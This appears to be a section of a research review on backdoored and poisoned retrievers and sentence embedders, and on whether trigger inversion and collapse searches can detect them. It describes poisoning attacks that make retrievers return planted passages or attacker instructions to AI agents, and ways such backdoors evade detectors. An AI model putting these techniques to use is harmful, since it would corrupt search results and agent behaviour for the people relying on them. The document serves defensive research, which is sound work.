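A backdoor in the document encoder could move any passage containing a trigger phrase close to many queries. The attacker would need to get the phrase into the collection, for instance through a product description or a public wiki. To look for such a backdoor, the defender would add tokens to unrelated passages instead of queries. This search is harder to interpret because passages are longer than queries. In the Natural Questions dataset, passages average 79 words and queries 9, so one token makes up about 1.3% of a passage. The trigger's position can also matter, because E5 cuts off texts after 512 tokens and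 would never receive a trigger at the end of a longer document.

The query and passage encoders need separate baselines. Retriever training typically compares queries with passages, so it only indirectly controls the similarity between two queries or between two passages. The same $s(t)$ could therefore indicate strong collapse in one encoder and be ordinary for the other.

Some retrievers rank documents by inner product, which, unlike cosine similarity, scales with the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of a query's vector doubles every document's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but lengthening one document's vector raises its positive scores relative to the others. A backdoor could therefore lengthen a triggered passage's vector without changing its direction, and a search based on cosines would miss it.

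Changing both encoders could hide the collapse of the queries too. For example, query vectors and ordinary document vectors might have length 1, while the attacker's target document has a vector of length 10 in a direction that ordinary queries hardly use. If the trigger adds 0.1 to a query in that direction, the target's score rises by about 1, enough to match or beat any ordinary document. The triggered queries lose only about 1% of their spread, so $R$ is 0.01. This attack is calculated but untested, and it can't work on retrievers such as E5 that scale every embedding to length 1. For other retrievers, a defender should check the lengths of the document vectors before trusting a collapse search on the queries.

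### Adversarial passages in clean retrievers

Optimised text can greatly affect the results of a retriever that nobody has tampered with. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked several unmodified public retrievers, using HotFlip-style token swaps to optimise 50-token passages to be as similar as possible to many training queries at once. On Contriever, which was pretrained without labelled question-passage pairs, a single such passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, in a collection of about 2.7 million other passages. On DPR and ANCE, which were trained with labelled pairs, one passage succeeded for at most 1% of questions.

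In this attack, the attacker adds a document whose embedding lies close to those of many queries, and leaves the queries themselves unchanged. A collapsing trigger is text inside the queries that moves their embeddings closer together. The attack's 50 tokens make up the whole passage, whereas a trigger might be one token in a 13-token query. Zhong and colleagues also measure success by rank, and a passage can reach the top 20 without being especially similar to the query if the other passages are less similar.

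As with images, no vector's average cosine similarity to a set of queries can exceed about $\sqrt{s_0}$, which is 0.47 when the baseline $s_0$ is 0.22 and 0.87 when it is 0.75. When the baseline is high, the queries are already close together, so one vector can be fairly close to all of them. Li and colleagues cut the attack's time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes by optimising each passage against the average of a batch of query embeddings.

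A collapse search on the query encoder would not find these passages, because it never compares queries with documents. A scan for text that ranks highly for many queries would find them, but it would also flag clean Contriever. Adding a 50-token adversarial passage to each 12-token query would probably make the queries collapse too, but according to the calculation for mean pooling, 50 ordinary tokens would have much the same effect.

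### Short strings that collapse clean embedders

A more serious concern for the scan is that a few well-chosen tokens might pull queries together even in a clean embedder. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used a similar search as an attack. They left the embedder unchanged and looked for a trigger that would make an AI agent retrieve false entries from its memory. One term in their loss pushes triggered queries away from the clusters of ordinary ones, and another pulls the triggered queries towards each other. Plots of the embeddings show the triggered queries gathering into a compact cluster as the search proceeds.

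With a one-token trigger and 32 planted entries, 79.0% of triggered queries retrieved only planted entries. The planted entries contained the same trigger, which helped them match, and the paper doesn't report how similar the triggered queries were to each other, so this result doesn't show that one token made them nearly identical. On an agent for autonomous driving, removing the loss that rewards closeness lowered retrieval success from 80.0% to 63.0%. Evidently, an optimiser can find an effective trigger for a clean embedder even when the trigger is very short.

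Some tokens affect embeddings much as a backdoor trigger would, although nobody planted them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, searched 40 public embedding checkpoints, including several versions of E5, and found 868 "sticky tokens", or about 22 per checkpoint. Inserting a sticky token eight times into one sentence of a pair pulls the pair's similarity towards a fixed value, typically the average similarity between the model's token embeddings. For ST5-base, that value is about 0.8, and one sticky token is the Romanian word "lucrarea". Sticky tokens attract an unusually large share of the model's attention, and a backdoor trigger could dominate an embedding in the same way.

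These results suggest collapse but do not measure it directly, because only one sentence of each pair contained the token. If a text with the token has the same similarity to every other text, whatever its original content, its embedding can't vary much. In the ideal case, where the other texts' embeddings span the whole space and all the similarities are exactly equal, only one embedding is possible. Adding the token to both sentences should then bring their similarity close to 1, not 0.8. Real sticky tokens only approximate this case, and nobody appears to have tested pairs with the token in both sentences.

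Eight copies of a sticky token added to a 12-token query make up 40% of the resulting text, so a scan limited to one or two tokens might not detect them. A scan that allows eight tokens would probably flag some clean embedders. The damage to search varies greatly between models. Sticky tokens lowered ST5-base's score on NFCorpus, a medical search dataset, from 28.64 to 13.65, but E5-base's only from 37.09 to 37.01.

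### Calibrating on clean checkpoints

Running the same search on clean checkpoints could separate a strong backdoor from these natural effects. If every clean embedder needs at least six tokens to reach $R=0.95$ and the suspect needs one, the difference is hard to explain by ordinary optimisation. If some clean embedders also need only one or two, $k^*$ is weak evidence of a backdoor, and the defender would have to rely on the value of $R$ at each length. Nobody has published these measurements for clean embedders, so it is unclear which case applies.

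The clean checkpoints must closely resemble the suspect. Contriever and DPR are both dense retrievers built on BERT-sized networks, but an optimised passage can exploit one far more easily than the other. Further training of the same model also matters. Zhong and colleagues report that one passage succeeded for 84.2% of questions on the original Contriever but for 0.5% on a version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues reran the original code, got 48.4% for the fine-tuned version, and suspected a typo in the earlier paper. The gap between the two versions is still large, but a calibration based on the 0.5% figure would have been badly wrong.

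Search results also vary from run to run. In Li and colleagues' faster version of the attack, the success rate of a single passage on the fine-tuned Contriever averaged 44.6% over five random starts, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points. A token search for collapse could be just as unstable, so each checkpoint, clean or suspect, needs several random starts and the same computing budget. Otherwise, a suspect checkpoint might look worse only because the defender searched it more thoroughly.

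If a string recovered from the suspect encoder also collapses a clean reference encoder, it is probably a natural effect. If it works only on the suspect, it could be either a backdoor trigger or an ordinary adversarial string, because adversarial strings may not transfer between models. Zhong and colleagues' passages exploit clean retrievers, yet they worked on fewer than 0.5% of queries when moved to a similar model and on none when moved to a different family. AgentPoison's triggers transferred much better. It is fairer to search each checkpoint separately and compare the best strings found.

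The number of clean checkpoints limits how strong the evidence can be. A clean suspect comparable to $M$ other clean checkpoints would still show the strongest collapse with probability $1/(M+1)$. Getting this probability below 5% requires at least 20 clean checkpoints. Popular embedders have many fine-tuned versions, but versions of one base model share most of its quirks, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained models. For an embedder that a single developer trained from scratch, there may be no comparable clean checkpoint.

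## What tests on backdoored retrievers show

Xu and colleagues appear to have published the only figures for trigger inversion on a backdoored retriever, in a September 2026 study. Their detector, the displacement search mentioned in the previous section, separates triggered questions from clean ones fairly well for one backdoor and less well for another. However, they give no results for a clean retriever, so the figures don't show whether the detector can tell a backdoored checkpoint from a clean one.

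### The backdoors

Xu and colleagues backdoored E5 and Contriever by fine-tuning them on about 27,500 clean examples and 2,750 poisoned ones. The detection tests cover two of the attacks from the previous section, both triggered by the word "author". One suppresses supporting evidence by retrieving passages of little relevance, and the other always retrieves the same existing article on Pavia Cathedral.

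Both backdoors are effective and hard to notice in normal use. With the second, at least 99.8% of triggered questions retrieved the cathedral article in every round of an AI agent's search, while under 3% of clean questions retrieved it at all. Suppressing evidence lowered the agent's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, by 19 to 31 points out of 100. On clean questions, this backdoor changed the score by less than 2 points. Users can trigger it by accident if they ask a question containing "author", such as "Who is the author of...?"

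The attacks worked on both retrievers, but the answer scores reported with the detection results match those for E5, so Xu and colleagues probably ran the detectors only on E5.

### How the detector works

The detector needs the suspect encoder, a clean reference encoder and a pool of unlabelled questions.

1. The defender draws 128 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, without knowing which ones contain the trigger.
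2. They place one soft token in front of each question and compute embeddings with both encoders, with and without the soft token.
3. They adjust the soft token for 120 steps, using 32 questions at a time, so that it moves the suspect's embeddings a long way and the reference encoder's embeddings less.
4. They compare the finished soft token with the word embedding of each token in the other 872 questions. A question's score is the highest cosine similarity that any of its tokens reaches.

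Write $E$ for the suspect encoder, $E_0$ for the reference encoder, $u$ for the soft token and $D_E(x,u)$ for the displacement of question $x$, which is again 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embeddings with and without the added token. The search minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[D_E(x,u)-0.5\,D_{E_0}(x,u)\big]+0.01\,\Omega(u)$$

The last term penalises a soft token whose length differs from that of an average word embedding. Every step also rescales the soft token to that length, so the penalty should have almost no effect.

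The formula subtracts only half of the reference encoder's displacement, so a soft token that moves both encoders' embeddings by 0.2 scores the same as one that moves only the suspect encoder's embeddings, by 0.1. The search can therefore return a token that disrupts both encoders and has nothing to do with the backdoor.

If the search works, the soft token ends up near the word embedding of "author", and every question containing that word gets a high score. Telling these questions from clean ones is easier than recovering the trigger, because "author" only has to be closer to the soft token than any word in the clean questions is. The scores would then be perfect even if the nearest entry in the whole vocabulary were some rare token.

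The objective has no term for collapse, so a soft token can map every question to a different embedding and still get the best possible score. DECREE and LMSanitator both require the outputs to be similar. The objective also has no term for trigger size, because the size is fixed at one token. The results therefore do not test the collapse search proposed for retrievers in the previous section.

The tests also provide little evidence about Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, although Xu and colleagues label two entries in their results with those names. Both entries use the objective and scoring described above, in separately recorded runs. Neither compares pattern sizes across classes, as Neural Cleanse does, or searches over a list of words, as PICCOLO does. Any difference between the two entries therefore reflects how much one method's results vary between runs.

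### Results on 1,000 questions

The main test uses 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. Thirty of them contain the word "author". Xu and colleagues ran the detector 200 times, each time drawing 128 questions at random and scoring the other 872, of which about 26 were triggered.

They measure each run by its AUROC, which is the AUC of earlier sections written as a percentage, here for ranking triggered questions above clean ones. A value of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. They then average the distance from 50 over the runs:

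$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{AUROC}_i-50\big|$$

The largest possible $\Delta$ is 50. In practice, $\Delta$ should be above 0 even for random scores, because they would miss 50 by a few points in each run. With 26 triggered questions among 872, independent random scores would give a $\Delta$ of about 4.6.

The table includes five other tests that Xu and colleagues adapted for retrievers.

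| Test | What it scores | $\Delta$, evidence suppressed | $\Delta$, one fixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neural Cleanse" | Closest word to the soft token | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| "PICCOLO" | The same, in separate runs | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Spectral Signatures | Position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Activation Clustering | Closeness to the smaller of two clusters of embeddings | 41.22 | 35.29 |
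| Top-K instability | Change in the retrieved documents after adding an ordinary word | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| STRIP | Unusual variety in the documents retrieved after mixing in other questions | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP | Unusual displacement after adding an ordinary word | 11.35 | 6.33 |

The two inversion entries differ by less than 2 points for either backdoor. Elsewhere in the results, they differ by 7.5 points on the same checkpoint, which is more than chance would easily produce over 200 runs each. The two sets of runs may therefore differ in some setting that the paper doesn't mention.

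Inversion separated the questions less well when the backdoor always retrieved the cathedral article than when it suppressed evidence. The detector measures only displacement, and the attack that suppresses evidence trains for displacement more directly, by pairing each triggered question with one of the passages least similar to it. The cathedral article may be no further from most questions than any other unrelated text, so a soft token unrelated to "author" could displace the embeddings just as far and mislead the search. Xu and colleagues did not try adding a collapse term, which might help with this backdoor because attacks that send every question to one document are the most likely to cause collapse.

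Three of the simpler tests did better than inversion on both backdoors. The best, Spectral Signatures, finds the direction in which the embeddings of the 128 sampled questions vary most, then scores each remaining question by how far it lies from the average along that direction. It needs neither a trigger search nor a reference encoder, but it depends on triggered questions being in the sample. On average, only about four of the 128 contain "author". A defender who scans a checkpoint before deployment would normally have no triggered questions.

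The attacker can also process the checkpoint further before releasing it. Doing so roughly halved the $\Delta$ of both inversion entries, but triggered questions still retrieved the wrong documents.

### What the average distance hides

The distance from 50 doesn't show whether an AUROC is above or below 50. AUROCs of 90 and 10 both add 40 points to the average, although at 10 the clean questions usually score higher than the triggered ones. Xu and colleagues use this measure so that runs above and below 50 don't cancel out, and because in some tests either group can legitimately score higher.

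Top-K instability, for example, had an AUROC of 16.05 on the fixed-document backdoor, far below chance. This makes sense because a triggered question keeps retrieving the cathedral article when someone adds another word, so its results are unusually stable. A defender who expected this could treat low instability scores as suspicious, and the test would work well.

A question containing the trigger should be closer to the soft token, so the inversion detector's AUROC should not fall below 50. For the fixed-document backdoor, the "Neural Cleanse" entry had an average AUROC of 64.29. If every run had been above 50, $\Delta$, the average distance of AUROC from 50, would have been 14.29, but it was 24.98. Runs below 50 contributed half of the difference, about 5.3 points. One run can fall at most 50 points short, so at least 22 of the 200 runs must have ranked the questions in the wrong direction.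 The same calculation for the "PICCOLO" entry, with an average AUROC of 67.74, gives at least 18 runs.

A defender cannot correct these runs, because they could tell that the ranking is reversed only if they already knew which questions contain the trigger. The average AUROC is therefore a better guide to the detector's practical value than $\Delta$. Values of 64 and 68 are better than chance but far too low for a reliable filter.

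The direction was much more consistent for the backdoor that suppresses evidence, at least on a second set of 1,000 questions, from TriviaQA. The "Neural Cleanse" entry had an average AUROC of 90.15 there and a $\Delta$ of 41.54, so nearly all of the separation was in the right direction. But that set contains only eight triggered questions. The MuSiQue results for this backdoor include $\Delta$ but no average AUROC.

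### Triggered questions and backdoored checkpoints

Xu and colleagues say the test's main limit is that it measures how well a detector separates inputs and gives no "model-level verdict". An input-level detector ranks questions by how likely they are to contain a trigger, given a retriever that has a backdoor, while a checkpoint-level detector has to determine whether the retriever has a backdoor at all.

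Success at the first task doesn't imply success at the second. The detector returns a soft token whether or not the retriever has a backdoor, and some questions will always be closer to that token than others. The 200 runs don't help with this either, because they vary only which questions are drawn. They all use the same pool of 1,000 questions and one checkpoint per backdoor.

Questions that contain the trigger "author" tend to be about books and writers, so even a clean retriever may place their embeddings close together. A test could then separate them from the other questions by their subject. Running the same seven tests on the original retriever would show how much of each $\Delta$ comes from the backdoor. Comparing the questions with copies that replace "author" with "writer" would be another useful check.

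The soft token search could still be used in a checkpoint scan, because only the last step needs triggered questions. A defender could score a checkpoint by the final value of the search objective. A large value would be suspicious if no soft token displaced a clean retriever's embeddings much more than it displaced the reference encoder's. It is unknown whether this condition holds, and there is reason to doubt it because soft triggers disrupted clean language encoders in earlier studies.

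Testing such a scan would require the following:

- many clean and backdoored retrievers, trained separately and with different triggers, so that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks;
- a fixed threshold that the researchers choose before they see the test models;
- a false-alarm rate, measured on the clean retrievers;
- a search that works without a clean reference encoder, since a defender often has none.

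The number of clean retrievers matters most. Zero false alarms among 59 clean models would rule out a false-alarm rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 clean models, and even at 1%, most alarms would be false if backdoored retrievers are rare. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean image encoders, but Xu and colleagues' detection results include no clean retriever.

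Xu and colleagues also don't provide a cutoff that a defender could use. They compute some results at a cutoff set so that 5% of the clean questions in the test set score above it, but a defender couldn't set it this way without already knowing which questions are clean.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a US programme that evaluated backdoor scanners at the level of whole models. The programme scored scanners by AUC and by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Inversion methods reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds, and one team's inversion method had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. The report also warns that inversion assumes a consistent trigger with a small footprint in the model's features. Several retriever attacks do not meet this assumption.

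### Where a clean reference encoder comes from

Xu and colleagues test with the original retriever, from which the attacker started, as the reference encoder. This is the best case for the defender, because every difference between the two encoders comes from the attacker's fine-tuning. It is also slightly odd, since a defender who has the clean original could use that instead.

A reference encoder is more useful when the suspect offers something the original lacks, such as better results on medical documents, but then the two encoders also differ for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning on medical text should change how strongly a word like "acute" moves an embedding, and a defender searching for differences could mistake this change for a backdoor. The defender would have to run the same comparison on several clean fine-tuned versions to learn how large such differences normally are.

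A defender with a close reference encoder may be able to find one-token triggers without a soft token, by adding each entry in BERT's vocabulary to 128 questions and comparing how far the embeddings move in the two encoders. That takes about 7.8 million encodings, or 13 minutes at the speed of 10,000 per second assumed earlier. If "author" moved the suspect's embeddings much more than the reference encoder's, it would stand out.

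If an unknown developer trained the retriever from scratch, there may be no suitable reference. Another public embedder could serve as the reference in the formula, because each displacement compares an encoder only with itself, so the two embedding spaces don't have to match. But ordinary words may affect two unrelated models very differently. AMDET failed without a reference, which suggests that doing without one may also be difficult.

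### Other attacks on retrievers

Earlier papers on retriever backdoors mostly tested defences that examine queries or documents. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced BaD-DPR, a retriever whose backdoor is triggered by 27 types of grammatical error. They poisoned a fifth of the training data and planted 10,000 passages in a collection of 21 million. On SQuAD questions, 52% of queries with errors retrieved at least one planted passage in the top five results, compared with 1.5% of queries without errors.

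Long and colleagues tried three defences, none of them trigger inversion. Paraphrasing a query can remove its errors, but they consider this impractical because it may also change the user's meaning. The other two defences look for odd passages in the collection, one using the probability a language model assigns to the text and the other using the length of the embedding. The probability check could not easily tell planted passages from normal ones.

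Xu and colleagues' detector would probably struggle with BaD-DPR even if its search found a soft token that activates the backdoor. The detector scores a question by its most suspicious word, but many grammatical errors, such as a missing article, don't produce a suspicious word.

The triggers in *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) should be much easier to find. Some are rare tokens such as "cf", "mn" and "tq", which a scan of the vocabulary would reach in minutes, and others are ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?". When the triggers were rare tokens, one language model gave the attacker's exact answer to 90% of triggered questions from Natural Questions, compared with 5% when it used a clean retriever and database.

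Cheng and colleagues do not test any detector in that paper's main experiments. They propose clustering the document database to look for suspicious groups of passages, which could reveal planted documents but would not examine the retriever itself. Their plot of the embedding space shows the different backdoors pointing in different directions. If all the queries with one trigger gather along one direction, a collapse search might find them, but the plot alone doesn't show how tightly they gather.

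Xu and colleagues also describe *Backdoored Retrievers*, in which Clop and Teglia's attack directs queries about a chosen topic to a document containing malicious instructions. Xu and colleagues mention no inversion test of this attack. Even a successful search would be hard to interpret, as in the earlier example of queries about vaccines.

A trigger search has even less to find when an attack targets selected queries. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) edits a retriever so that a particular question retrieves the attacker's instructions to the language model. A small network, trained beforehand, computes the change to the weights. In tests that edited Contriever for one question at a time, the instructions appeared in the top five results for each targeted question from Natural Questions, while standard retrieval measures on other queries fell by about 1 point or less.

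Dai and colleagues report that the edited retriever evades backdoor and integrity checks on the model itself. It would not be surprising if the retriever also evaded trigger inversion, because the attack has no word or phrase that makes the retriever return wrong results for unrelated queries. A defender with the exact original model could see that the weights differ, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes them.

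The same technique could make a larger checkpoint-level test quicker. Training the editing network for one question takes under six minutes, and each edit then takes a few seconds. Producing a hundred backdoored retrievers is therefore feasible, but if they all start from Contriever, researchers would learn little from them about other models. Finding enough independently trained clean retrievers would probably be harder.

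### Sentence embedders

In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) backdoored BERT-based sentence embedders with an attack called BadCSE. They assume a third party takes a clean public model and adds a backdoor while improving its sentence embeddings by contrastive training. The triggers are five rare tokens, including "cf" and "mb", inserted at random positions. The main experiments measure how well the backdoor works and whether it carries over to classifiers, but do not include trigger inversion.

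A defender facing this attack would know the clean original, BERT, but it would make a poor reference encoder. On a standard sentence similarity test, BERT's embeddings score 49.86, while the backdoored embedder scores between 78 and 86 on clean sentences, depending on the version. Contrastive training has changed the embeddings so much that many ordinary words could affect the two models differently. A clean embedder trained with the same recipe would be a better reference, if the defender can find or train one.

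The two versions of BadCSE would produce opposite results in a collapse search. The targeted version maps every triggered text to the embedding of one sentence. Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.7% when they train with labelled sentence pairs. They define this rate in two ways, one of which is similarity to the target. If the figure is an average cosine similarity of 0.977, the average similarity between triggered texts must be at least $0.977^2$, or about 0.95. A collapse search over single tokens should then find the triggers easily if ordinary texts are much less similar to each other.

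The other version trains the embedder to reverse each triggered text's embedding, so that $E(x)$ becomes $-E(x)$. When only one sentence in each pair contained the trigger, this turned a strong positive correlation with human similarity ratings, 85.66 on a scale from −100 to 100, into a strong negative one of −82.21. Yet if both texts contain the trigger, their similarity to each other stays the same, because

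$$\cos(-u,-v)=\cos(u,v)$$

A perfect reversal would therefore leave the average similarity between texts unchanged, so a collapse search would not detect the trigger. LMSanitator would also discard it. But the displacement would be 2, the largest that cosine similarity allows, so the objective Xu and colleagues use should be well suited to finding the trigger.
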